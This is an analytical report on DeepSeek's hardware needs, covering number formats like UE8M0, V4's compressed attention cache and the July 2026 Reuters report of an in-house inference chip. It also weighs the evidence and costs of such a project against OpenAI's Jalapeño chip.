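| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| Keep running totals in 32 bits, or let users choose the precision | The H800 keeps too few bits, which makes long sums inaccurate |
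| Apply scales for small blocks inside the tensor cores | Copying partial sums to other cores wastes time |
| Compress and decompress numbers in hardware | Converting to and from LogFMT in software costs too much |
| Give communication its own processor, and treat links inside and between servers as one network | Communication took up 20 multiprocessors in training |
| Let operators give some traffic priority | Copying KV caches can delay expert traffic |
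| Connect the server's processor and its accelerators directly | PCIe is too slow for moving large caches and parameters |
| Join more accelerators with very fast links | Communication between experts limits how quickly each user gets an answer |
| Guarantee the order in which data arrives | Senders otherwise lose time on an extra confirmation |
| Stack memory on top of the processor | HBM has not kept up with the growth of models |
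| Detect errors that existing memory checks miss | An unnoticed error can spread through a long training run |

Of the requests, the one for faster links could affect users most. Zhao and colleagues had calculated a speed of 67 tokens per second for each user. When they repeated the calculation for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs can each send 900 gigabytes per second, they got about 1,200. They had not tested this, and they assumed that computation would take no longer than communication.

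The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also requests chips that convert numbers to FP8 as they arrive from memory. An H800 reads 128 BF16 values from memory, converts them, writes the FP8 versions back and then reads those again to multiply them, moving 512 bytes in total. Converting the values as they arrived would move only the original 256 bytes.

Several of these requests mainly concern training. A small inaccuracy in a running total matters more when it affects trillions of tokens of training than when it affects one answer, and an inference service can rerun a failed query with little lost work. The most useful requests for an inference chip are those for small-block scaling, fast links and better ways to store and move the KV cache.

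### DeepGEMM and the origin of UE8M0

DeepSeek published some of its workarounds as open-source software. One is DeepGEMM, a matrix multiplication library with fast FP8 routines that use small-block scales on Nvidia GPUs. Ecosyste.ms' *DeepGEMM*, a catalogue entry for the project, gives a creation date of 13 February 2025, and more than 4,700 GitHub users had bookmarked the project by early March, so Huxiu is wrong to place its release alongside that of V3.1 in August 2025. DeepSeek wrote the library in CUDA for Nvidia's chips, and other chips, including Huawei's, need their own versions. Huxiu is therefore also wrong to suggest that chip designers could run it directly.

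DeepSeek chose an FP8 variant for V3.1 with Chinese chips in mind. The variant changed only the scales, which used a format called UE8M0. The name means an unsigned number with eight exponent bits, which set its size, and no mantissa bits, which would hold its digits. A UE8M0 scale can therefore only be a power of two, such as 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

UE8M0 scales are always powers of two, which makes the circuits simpler because multiplying by a power of two only changes a number's exponent. The drawback is that the scales fit the data less closely. If the largest value in a block is 500, the ideal scale is about 1.12, which brings it down to FP8's maximum of 448. With UE8M0 the scale has to be 2, so the largest stored value is 250 and the range above that goes unused.

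The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops standards for data-centre hardware, published a standard for "microscaling" formats in 2023. In that standard, each block of 32 values shares an eight-bit power-of-two scale called E8M0. UE8M0 is the same format with "unsigned" added to the name. DeepSeek therefore did not invent it, although Huxiu credits the company with defining it and describes it as the first format from a model company that chip makers adapted to.

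DeepSeek's engineers wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024 that their method was very close to microscaling, and that Nvidia had announced support for such formats in its Blackwell GPUs. V3 already used power-of-two scales for some activations. DeepGEMM takes 32-bit scales on Hopper GPUs but requires UE8M0 on Blackwell, so the format suits Nvidia's newer chips as well as Chinese ones.

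DeepSeek's contribution was to adopt the format in a widely used open model, which gave Chinese chip makers a good reason to support it. It made a similar choice for FP4. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, its engineers used MXFP4, the Open Compute version, in one part of V4's attention so that the model would run on as many kinds of hardware as possible, although other FP4 formats had been more accurate in their tests.

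### V4's two compressed paths

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but the number of entries still grows with every token. At V3's 70 kilobytes per token, a conversation that filled V4's million-token limit would take up 70 gigabytes. DeepSeek therefore merged the entries of neighbouring tokens in V4, using two methods in alternating layers.

Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four tokens into one entry. A small component called an indexer then compares the new token with a short summary of each entry and selects the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash. The model applies full attention only to these and can still find specific details in a long text.

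Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to read them all and get a rough view of the whole text. In both methods, the model also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most.

DeepSeek compared the result with V3.2, its previous large model, which has the same number of parameters as V3. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. DeepSeek made these estimates itself, for the length at which compression helps most. In a short conversation, V4-Pro may well need more computation than V3.2, since it uses about a third more parameters per token.

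V4-Pro's published dimensions allow the 10% to be converted into gigabytes. The first two of the model's 61 layers merge 128 tokens, and the other 59 alternate between merging four and merging 128. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) lists 21 layers that merge four tokens and 20 that merge 128 among the 41 alternating layers of V4-Flash. If V4-Pro follows the same order, it has 30 layers that merge four tokens and 31 that merge 128.

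Each entry contains 512 numbers, 448 of them in FP8 and 64 in BF16, which makes 576 bytes. In the four-token layers, the indexer's summary adds 128 numbers in FP4, or 64 bytes. For a million tokens:

- layers that merge four tokens: 30 × 250,000 entries × 640 bytes = 4.80 gigabytes
- layers that merge 128 tokens: 31 × 7,812 entries × 576 bytes = 0.14 gigabytes
- total: 4.94 gigabytes

The scales and the uncompressed recent tokens would add a few per cent. If V4-Pro's 4.94 gigabytes is 10% of V3.2's cache, V3.2 would need about 49 gigabytes. An H800 that stored nothing else could hold 16 such conversations for V4-Pro, but only one for V3.2.

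V4-Pro also reads only about 0.64 gigabytes of this cache, or 13%, for each new token. The indexers read all their summaries, which come to 0.48 gigabytes, the layers that merge 128 tokens read another 0.14, and the selected entries add about 0.02. Most of the other 87% consists of four-token entries, and each layer uses fewer than one in 200 of these at a time. A chip for V4 could in principle keep them in slower, cheaper memory if it could fetch the selected ones quickly. This would not be easy, because the selection can change with every token and every layer.

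Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, points out that the savings have a drawback, because the model can access older text only in compressed form. The design also makes the software more complicated. Standard methods for managing a KV cache are built for layers that store similar entries under similar rules. V4's layers store entries of different sizes and discard them at different times, so DeepSeek had to design a new cache layout and write attention code to match it.

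Huxiu argues that no existing chip was built for this pattern, but existing chips can run it. The experiments in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* ran V4-Flash on two Nvidia B200 GPUs using vLLM, a common open-source program for serving models. A specialised chip might run V4 more cheaply.

The pattern also proved short-lived, because in V4.1-Flash DeepSeek dropped the 128-token path and shared cache entries between layers instead.

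### How V4 changed the requests

By 2026, better software had made DeepSeek's engineers less concerned about the links between chips. In V4, they divided the experts into small groups, so a chip can compute with one group while it exchanges data for the next. They tested this on Nvidia and Huawei hardware and reported speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times for work that needs quick responses.

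They also calculated how fast the links need to be. Let h be the length of a token's internal representation and d the internal width of an expert, which is 3,072 in V4-Pro. Sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes of traffic, and the expert performs 6hd operations on it. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 in V4-Pro. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed Huawei announced for the Ascend 950, would need links of about 163 gigabytes per second to hide the traffic completely. The engineers write in *DeepSeek-V4* that bandwidth beyond that point brings diminishing returns, and they encourage designers to aim for this balance between computation and bandwidth.

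The V4 calculation seems to contradict the 2025 paper because the two have different goals. The V4 calculation is about keeping busy chips from waiting for data. Zhao and colleagues calculated how quickly a system could answer each user if computation took almost no time, and found that faster links raised the ceiling from 67 tokens per second to 1,200. A company that mainly wants cheap inference could therefore spend less on links than one that wants the fastest possible answers.

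The V4 report adds requests for more power headroom and faster signals between chips. Running computation, memory and communication at full speed together can exceed a chip's power limit and force it to slow down. The engineers also noted that V4's combination of FP4 parameters and FP8 activations ran no faster on existing hardware than FP8 alone, although a future chip could in theory handle it a third more efficiently.

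### Which requests newer chips already meet

Nvidia's Blackwell generation meets several of the 2025 requests. Its tensor cores apply scales to small blocks, which removes one of the main reasons for copying partial sums out of them. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with fast links and connects them directly to the servers' processors. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card supports four parallel networks, which Zhao and colleagues wanted for building large clusters cheaply.

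Huawei has addressed some of these limitations. Its Unified Bus uses one system for links within and between servers, and Zhao and colleagues mention it as a new approach to the problem. Huawei also listed support for microscaled FP8 and FP4 when it announced the Ascend 950. If the finished chips work as announced, a Chinese supplier can provide two of the features DeepSeek most wanted.

Other requests from DeepSeek were still unmet when V4 came out. V4's experts returned their results in BF16, although DeepSeek had developed LogFMT for that stage, and existing chips gave no extra speed for mixed FP4 and FP8 calculations. Neither Blackwell nor the Ascend 950 stacks memory directly on the processor, which would be a much larger change.

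US export rules also keep DeepSeek from buying the Nvidia chips that meet its requests. Even the H200, a Hopper chip like the H800, lacks Blackwell's support for small-block scales. The H800's problems therefore still mattered to DeepSeek in 2026, after Nvidia had solved some of them for other customers.

Together, the papers partly specify an inference chip. They give the number formats, the size of the scaled blocks, the cache needed per token and the right balance between computation and communication. They do not specify the chip's memory capacity, power use or cost, the choices that would define a particular product.

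The papers are also weak evidence that DeepSeek was already planning its own chip. Its engineers addressed their suggestions to hardware makers in general and published them where Nvidia, Huawei and everyone else could use them, as a customer hoping for better products would. The papers do show that DeepSeek had people who understood in detail what its models needed from hardware, which is knowledge any chip project would have to start with.

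## The Reuters report of July 2026 and the evidence for it

Seven weeks after Liang told investors that he hoped DeepSeek would not have to design its own chips, Reuters reported that the company was already developing one. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the information was not public. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

### What the three sources said

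All three people gave Reuters the core of the story, but some details came from only one or two of them.

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek is developing its own AI chip | Three |
| The chip is for inference and not for training | Three |
| The project is at an early stage | Three |
| DeepSeek is approaching outside partners and has held talks with chip-design, foundry and memory companies | Three |
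| DeepSeek has hired more chip designers in recent months, privately and without advertising on public job sites | Two |
| The project began about a year earlier | One |

"Early stage" could describe anything from a feasibility study to a half-finished design. DeepSeek was presumably closer to the feasibility study, since it was still talking to design firms and foundries. Huxiu's conclusion that DeepSeek had not yet chosen a design partner seems fair. Its claim that DeepSeek had barely begun the design work is less certain, because it is based partly on the company's public job advertisements, which would not show what privately hired engineers were doing.

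Only one of Reuters' sources gives a starting date, which would put the beginning of the project around July 2025. That is plausible. Washington had restricted the H20 that April, DeepSeek's engineers had just published their requests to chip designers, and the *Financial Times* reported the failed training attempt on Huawei's chips in August. Huxiu, however, suggests that DeepSeek put a chip on its agenda after releasing V4 in April 2026, because no existing chip suited the new model. If Reuters' source is right, the project began about nine months before V4's release, so V4 cannot have prompted it.

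Much of the Reuters article is the agency's own background. Reuters says the project could reduce dependence on Nvidia and Huawei, but does not say that its sources gave this as a motive. It also estimates that Huawei has about half of China's $50 billion AI chip market and is losing ground to Alibaba and Baidu. A DeepSeek chip could add to Huawei's difficulties, but Reuters does not cite any of its three sources as saying so.

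Other outlets blurred these distinctions when retelling the story. *DeepSeek begins in-house AI chip development to cut reliance on NVIDIA* (Wu, 2026) credits Reuters with the news and says that DeepSeek aims to reduce its inference costs and that its team covers chip architecture, verification and software. Both statements are plausible, since any chip team needs those skills, but neither is in the Reuters article, and Wu mentions no separate reporting.

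Chen Junda (2026), in *DeepSeek造芯进展曝出！梁文锋3年前或已战略布局*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, writes that DeepSeek declined to comment, but Reuters received no answer. A refusal would at least have shown that someone at the company had dealt with the question. The headline also suggests that Liang may have planned the move three years earlier. The evidence is a set of remarks from his 2023 and 2024 interviews about the chip embargo and his wish to deploy as much computing power as possible. These remarks show that he wanted more chips, but he could have bought them instead of making his own.

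Reuters does not say whether its sources work for DeepSeek, for a company DeepSeek approached or for someone else. A foundry employee, for example, might know about one meeting but little about the rest of the project. DeepSeek could also benefit from the story, because Huawei might offer better terms to a customer that seemed able to do without Huawei's chips. But there is no sign that anyone planted the story, and a leak meant to put pressure on Huawei would probably have described something more advanced than an early project still looking for partners. The three sources agree on the chip's purpose, its stage of development and the kinds of companies involved, which is fairly good evidence that the project existed in July 2026 but much weaker evidence that it will produce a chip.

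### Evidence from hiring

The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the only clear additional reporting two days later. It cited two people who said that DeepSeek had been hiring chip designers without advertising the jobs. The newspaper relied on Reuters for when the project began and how far it had progressed. It also quoted analysts on why AI companies want their own chips. Arisa Liu of Taiwan Industry Economics Services, for example, named closer integration of hardware and software and lower long-term running costs. She was explaining an industry trend and did not claim to know DeepSeek's plans.

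The newspaper's two sources may be the same two people who told Reuters about the hiring, since the accounts are almost identical and neither outlet identifies its sources. The newspaper therefore confirmed at least that Reuters had reported its sources accurately, and it may have raised the number of people who described the hiring from two to four.

DeepSeek might also want chip designers to help with Huawei's chips. In October 2026, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cited two people who said DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. Engineers who can read and criticise a chip design would be valuable in that work, so the hiring alone does not prove that DeepSeek is making its own chip. The reported talks with foundries are harder to explain this way, because Huawei would arrange manufacturing itself and a customer advising on its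 designs would have no obvious need to discuss it with a foundry.

Huxiu also mentions press reports from February 2025 that DeepSeek was looking for chip designers. These reports add little to the case, because Huxiu does not name the outlets or describe their evidence, and the same article gets the release date of DeepGEMM wrong. If the reports were accurate, the search began about five months before the date Reuters' source gave for the project, which would be a natural order of events.

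DeepSeek's public recruitment does not directly support the Reuters report. On 25 June 2026 the company advertised 33 kinds of job, its largest public hiring drive until then. *DeepSeek计划所有部门扩招一倍，还开放了一个特别岗位* (Yicai, 2026) reported that it planned to double the size of every department and had opened one position to people from any academic background. According to Huxiu, the jobs included work on compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip, and on communication software, storage and data-centre planning, but none was in chip design.

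Huxiu interprets the list as preparation for using an in-house chip on a large scale, but DeepSeek's other plans are enough to explain the vacancies. DeepSeek would need compiler engineers for its own chip, but it already needed them to move its models from Nvidia to Huawei, and Liang had told investors that he intended to build large computing clusters.

Two of Reuters' sources had said that DeepSeek was recruiting chip designers privately, so their absence from the list does not count against the report either. But it means outsiders cannot follow the project through job advertisements, often one of the few visible signs of a secret chip programme.

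DeepSeek's next large recruitment drive also did not visibly involve chip design. On 7 September Cui Tianyi, who leads its Harness team, announced about 150 vacancies at the company, which had about 400 employees. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *DeepSeek再度大规模招人* that they were mainly for engineers to build server software and the computing platform on which AI agents run. Cui said that users, machines and training jobs were increasing so quickly that the company had to upgrade or rewrite many of its systems.

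### Liang's own account

In a leaked transcript of his May meeting with investors, Liang mentions an in-house chip, but only as an option he hoped to avoid. The transcript is probably genuine but unconfirmed. His answer shows that he had considered the idea before the Reuters report appeared and had not ruled it out.

It is harder to reconcile with a project that had supposedly been running for ten months. Liang might have been guarded in front of a large group of investors, several of whom had technology businesses. Or the single source for the start date might have been wrong.

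A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had begun to explore a chip without committing to make one. In excerpts from the same meeting published by Jiemian News (2026) in *DeepSeek融资会议实录*, Liang says that formal projects should take up no more than half of his employees' time and that they can spend the rest investigating whatever they want. A few engineers could have studied chip designs for months under that arrangement. Recruiting specialists and meeting foundries would need management's approval, but a company can do both before it decides to pay for a finished chip.

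Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek leaves many things undone so that it can concentrate on its models. Building its own chip would be a large exception. He would presumably approve it only if he expected other companies' chips to remain too scarce, too expensive or too poorly suited to DeepSeek's models. His preference for buying is a reason to see the project as insurance, at least in May.

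### The June 2026 funding round

DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June 2026. Chinese reports put it at 50 to 51 billion yuan, or about $7.5 billion. Jiemian News gives the following approximate contributions.

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| The battery maker CATL and its investment affiliates | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | 3 each |
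| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 each |

Liang therefore supplied about 40% of the money himself, and the other investors contributed about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion). None of them is a foundry or a memory maker, so the investor list doesn't help identify who might produce a chip.

Reuters had reported in June that the round would value DeepSeek at between $52 billion and $59 billion. Those figures differ by $7 billion, the amount Reuters expected the company to raise, so they may be its value before and after the investment. Jiemian News puts the value after the round at more than $50 billion, which is consistent with either figure.

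A Huxiu article, republished from a WeChat account called AI超维度, claims that 60% to 70% of the new money would go to computing infrastructure and that DeepSeek had explicitly included an in-house chip in its plans. This would mean that DeepSeek had told its investors about the chip, which would be stronger evidence than an anonymous report. But the article quotes no investor, company statement or document on this point.

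Wu also predicts, also without giving a source, that chip development will become a priority for the money. Liang's reported remarks fit poorly with a firm commitment, since only a month before the round closed he still spoke of the chip as something DeepSeek might or might not do. They do support the broader claim about infrastructure, because he spoke at length about buying chips and building clusters.

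If Reuters is right that the project began in mid-2025, the funding round also cannot explain why it began, because DeepSeek was not yet taking outside money. The round did improve the company's ability to continue the project. Spending 60% of the 51 billion yuan on infrastructure would mean a budget of more than 30 billion yuan, which could pay for a chip and still buy many Huawei cards.

### What remains unreported

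No one has reported the chip's architecture or its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology that largely determines how many circuits fit on a chip and how much power they use. The type, amount and speed of its memory are also unknown. Without these details, nobody outside the project can estimate how well the chip would perform.

It is also unclear which models DeepSeek is designing the chip for. A specification written in mid-2025 would have been for V3 and closely related models. Since then the company has twice changed how its models store and read the KV cache, first in V4 and again in V4.1-Flash. The engineers may have revised their plans each time or kept to features that all these models share, such as small-block scaling.

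Reuters does not name the companies that DeepSeek approached or say whether any agreed to take part. No budget has become public. Huxiu mentions research and development costs of more than $400 million, but cites no source and appears to mean this as a general estimate for such a chip. The size of the team and the dates for tape-out and production are also unknown, as is whether DeepSeek would keep the chip for its own data centres or sell it to others who run its open models.

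### News from July to December 2026

DeepSeek had still not responded publicly by 11 July, according to *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* (Tingtong Tech, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost. No confirmation, denial or significant new detail about the chip appears to have emerged between then and early December.

The news about DeepSeek's hardware has been about Huawei instead. In September The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors that training models on more Chinese chips was a major priority. In October the outlet reported on the design of future Huawei chips. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes the relationship as reportedly closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer. In November *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950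 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) added that DeepSeek planned to use Huawei's chips as the main hardware for training its next large model.

These plans are consistent with the Reuters report because they mostly concern training, while the in-house chip is for inference. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* (2026), a second-hand summary of The Information's October article, describes Huawei engineers working in DeepSeek's offices on faster computation, better data transfer between processors and more efficient training. DeepSeek could leave training to Huawei and design a cheaper chip for answering users.

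But close cooperation could make an in-house chip less necessary. If Huawei builds the features DeepSeek wants and delivers enough chips at an acceptable price, Liang will have the outcome he told investors he preferred. DeepSeek may therefore have slowed or dropped its project since July, or it may be continuing in private. Five months without news is weak evidence either way, since a chip at an early stage in July would be unlikely to reach tape-out by December.

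## What designing an inference chip involves and when it pays

An advanced AI chip costs about $500 million to design, according to an industry estimate that Reuters reported in April 2026 and Tingtong Tech repeats. The sum covers design, engineering and validation, but spending it does not guarantee a chip that a foundry can mass-produce. DeepSeek could afford it out of the roughly $7.5 billion it raised in June. Whether the chip would save money depends largely on how many DeepSeek could use.

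### The stages of a chip project

Designing a chip starts with a specification of the models it must run, how quickly it must respond, how many users it must serve and how much it may cost. DeepSeek can write this itself, and its engineers have already published much of what it would contain. Tingtong Tech says that DeepSeek also sees real requests from tens of millions of users, whereas most chip companies have to guess what their customers will run.

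Architects then decide how many cores and how much memory the chip will have, and how to connect them. They test these choices in a simulator, a program that predicts how fast the chip would run a given model. DeepSeek's engineers can recognize a good result, but choosing between possible circuits is a different skill, and the company would have to hire people who have it.

Circuit design starts with logic designers, who write register-transfer level (RTL) code describing what each circuit does in every clock cycle. Physical designers then turn the code into transistors and wires, arrange them on the silicon and adjust the layout until every signal arrives on time. They rely on licensed software and ready-made blocks for functions such as memory connections and fast links. For Jalapeño, OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into silicon and supplied networking technology, and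 the manufacturer Celestica handled boards and racks, according to OpenAI (2026).

Verification runs alongside the design work. Engineers simulate the circuits in enormous numbers of situations to find mistakes, because they cannot patch a circuit after manufacture as they would a program. Huxiu writes that this often takes more labour than the design. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said his team starts hundreds of AI agents to work on verification, signal timing and circuit size.

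At tape-out, the foundry receives the finished design and makes the masks used to print it onto wafers. Huxiu estimates that one tape-out on an advanced process costs tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan, or very roughly $5 million to $15 million. If that is right, the fee is a few per cent of the total, and most of the money goes to engineers, software and purchased design blocks. A failed tape-out mainly causes delay, since the next batch of wafers takes months.

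After packaging, engineers test the first units and usually find things to change. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI already had a second version in the factory by August, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first. OpenAI also built in spare capacity, so a chip with a defective core or memory channel can still work.

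The chip also needs software, including a compiler, a driver that lets the server control it, and kernels, the routines for jobs such as attention and matrix multiplication. The kernels largely determine the chip's speed, and some of Jalapeño's run to about 3,000 lines. DeepSeek has good kernel programmers, who can start work on a simulator before any chips arrive. So it could do the work at the start and end of the project itself, but would have to hire or pay others for most of the work in between.

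### How long it takes

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance chip. The whole project took much longer. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers, speaking at the conference in August 2026, counted the nine months from the first RTL and dated the architecture to late 2024. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring and get about 16 months.

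| Step | Date for Jalapeño |
|---|---|
| OpenAI begins hiring the team | Mid-2024 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 |
| First RTL | About February 2025 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| First OpenAI model runs on the chip | Early 2026 |
| OpenAI publishes benchmarks | August 2026 |
| First use in data centres | Planned by the end of 2026 |
| Most of the scheduled production | Late 2027 |

The project therefore takes more than three years from hiring to volume production if it stays on schedule, which is still fast. Live in the Future, a technology blog, says newcomers are usually expected to take two to three years just to reach tape-out, and *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved typical development times.

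AI models explain part of the speed, though outsiders can't tell how much. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. It estimates that its models' suggestions shrank the vector units' circuits by about 13% and the matrix units' by about 10%, and it confirmed the improvements in finished chips, according to Ifeng Technology's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). In later work on AMD's GPUs, OpenAI says its models did in under five months what normally takes about a year. DeepSeek could try the same with its own models, but they would not shorten the wait at the foundry or the months of testing in data centres.

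Based on the start date given by one of Reuters' sources, DeepSeek's project was a year old in July 2026, and the company was still looking for partners. OpenAI's team had been writing RTL for several months by the time its project was a year old. If DeepSeek starts writing RTL in January 2027 and then matches OpenAI's pace, it would tape out that autumn and receive most of its first-generation chips in late 2029.

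### Choosing what goes on the chip

On a chip of fixed size and power, adding arithmetic units generally leaves less area and power for everything else. Jalapeño can perform 13.4 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second and read memory at 15.4 terabytes per second, or 870 operations per byte read. An FP4 parameter takes up half a byte and is used in two operations per token, so the chip has to process about 218 tokens each time it reads a parameter before arithmetic takes as long as reading memory. In FP8, the equivalent figure is about 295 tokens for Nvidia's H800, 125 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 37 for Nvidia's H20.

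OpenAI gave its inference-only chip a lot of arithmetic capacity because it needed this for reading prompts and processing large batches. DeepSeek would have a further reason to do the same if it kept using latent attention, which runs slowly on a chip with as little arithmetic capacity as the H20.

A chip's memory capacity determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. At half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up at least 800 gigabytes. Holding it requires at least four Jalapeños, with about 232 gigabytes each, or six Ascend 950DTs, with 144 gigabytes each.

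High theoretical bandwidth also helps little if the cores have to wait for data. OpenAI calculated that 128 Jalapeños together have enough bandwidth to give each user 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second without guessing ahead, but acknowledged that the real system falls well short. To narrow the gap, it gave each group of cores its own nearby slice of memory and a separate fast network for the most frequent exchanges. This reduces the fixed delays that left so much of the H100's bandwidth unused in tests with small models.

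Low-precision units save chip area as well as memory. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, the usual FP8 format has four, and FP4 has two, so each step down cuts the multiplier to about a quarter of its size, although the circuits around it shrink less. DeepSeek could build units for V4's mixture of FP4 and FP8, which existing chips do not speed up, but a future model may need more precision than the chip handles well.

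Getting the links between chips right costs less. Each Jalapeño can send 600 gigabytes per second to the other chips in a group of 128 and 200 gigabytes per second to a larger group of 2,048, and Shan and colleagues put the network at only about 10% of the system's cost. By the rule in DeepSeek's V4 report, a chip with Jalapeño's arithmetic speed would need almost 2,200 gigabytes per second to keep V4-Pro's expert traffic from delaying its arithmetic at full speed. But chips rarely reach full speed in decode. At 60 tokens per expert, memory would slow the arithmetic enough for 600 gigabytes per second to suffice.

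### One chip or two

A designer can also make separate chips for prefill and decode, as Huawei did with the 950PR and 950DT, so that each has only the memory and computing power its stage needs. OpenAI decided against this because the mix of work keeps changing. If an operator had 100 chips, half for each stage, and prefill made up 70% of the work one day, the 50 prefill chips could handle only 71% of the demand, and 29 of the decode chips would be idle. With 100 identical chips, the operator could meet all of the demand.

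Separate chips must also send the KV cache across a network between the stages, which takes time and power. This is much less of a problem for DeepSeek than for most companies. Over a 400-gigabit link, the 7 gigabytes that V3 stores for a 100,000-token conversation would take about 140 milliseconds to send, while the main cache of V4.1-Flash would take less than 2 milliseconds.

Shan and colleagues accept that separating prefill and decode can be the better choice where demand is large, stable and predictable. DeepSeek could also design only a decode chip and leave prefill to the Nvidia and Huawei hardware it owns. That chip would be a simpler first product, but it would depend on other companies' hardware. DeepSeek's engineers already know how to manage the split, because the V3 service ran the two stages on separate groups of GPUs.

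### The break-even point

Suppose a project has a fixed cost F, and each finished chip costs C to make. It does r times as much work as a chip the company could buy for price P. One custom chip then replaces bought chips worth rP and saves rP − C, so the project pays for itself after

F ÷ (rP − C) chips.

The table uses invented inputs: a fixed cost of $400 million, a price of $15,000 and a unit cost of $8,000.

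| Relative performance (r) | Saving per chip | Chips needed to break even | Value of the bought chips they replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $14,500 | 27,600 | $0.6 billion |
| 1.0 | $7,000 | 57,100 | $0.9 billion |
| 0.8 | $4,000 | 100,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 0.6 | $1,000 | 400,000 | $3.6 billion |
| Below 0.53 | None | Never | – |

The number of chips needed to break even depends more on the chip's performance than on its design cost. If the design cost F rises by 25% to $500 million, the project needs 25% more chips to break even, but it needs 75% more if the chip is 20% slower than the one it replaces.

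Running costs make a slow chip even less economical. A 700-watt chip uses about $1,500 of electricity in three years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding that to both P and C doesn't change the break-even at r = 1, but at r = 0.8 it rises to 108,000 chips, and the project never recovers its cost if r is below about 0.58. Servers, cables and buildings have the same effect, because a company needs more of them when each chip does less.

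The formula also assumes that the project succeeds. Shan and colleagues write that Meta and Microsoft have failed to get their AI chip programmes off the ground despite working on them for much longer than OpenAI. If only half of such projects produce a useful chip, a successful one has to save twice F for the company to break even on average, which takes about 114,000 chips at r = 1.

Even 57,000 custom chips would be a large number for DeepSeek, three and a half times the order of 16,000 Huawei cards mentioned in the leaked transcript of Liang's May meeting. The project looks smaller in money terms. It would have to replace $0.9 billion of purchases over the life of the chip, compared with Liang's best case of 20 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) for hardware spending in 2026 alone.

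Demand for tokens gives another check. Users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, put 4.66 trillion tokens through V4-Flash in one week of June, according to OpenRouter data cited by Tingtong Tech. If each chip matched the 1,850 tokens per second that DeepSeek's H800s averaged in decode, 57,000 chips would produce about 64 trillion tokens a week, nearly 14 times as many. OpenRouter does not count traffic on DeepSeek's own app and interface, and an operator needs spare chips for busy hours. Still, DeepSeek would need to serve far more than OpenRouter's traffic to fill that many chips.

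All this assumes that DeepSeek can buy as many chips as it wants at price P. If Huawei cannot deliver, the alternative to a custom chip is no chip, so a custom chip is worth whatever DeepSeek could earn from the users it now turns away or slows down, which might be much more than $15,000. But this holds only if DeepSeek can find manufacturing capacity that Huawei would not otherwise have used.

### Jalapeño as a test

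OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports results for three open models, including DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI compares chips by performance per kilowatt of rated power, because electricity limits its data centres. DeepSeek is short of chips, so performance per chip matters more to it. OpenAI's results can be converted to performance per chip using the rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for each in the GB300.

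| Model | Nvidia system | Peak output per kilowatt, relative to Nvidia | Peak output per chip, relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

At peak output on the two larger models, r is therefore about 0.8, and Jalapeño pays only because it is much cheaper than a GPU. But when each R1 user receives 169 tokens per second, the fastest the GB300 reached, Jalapeño produces 104 times as much per kilowatt, or about 52 times as much per chip, because the GB300 can reach that speed only by serving very few users at once. A company that sells fast answers would therefore calculate a far higher r than one that competes on price, as DeepSeek mostly has.

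OpenAI supplied these numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to optimise for than long conversations with many turns. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison, since they use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and were already reaching customers. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño produces about as many tokens per dollar as Rubin. The Rubin results used a technique that guesses tokens ahead, which can cut the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be, while the Jalapeño results did not.

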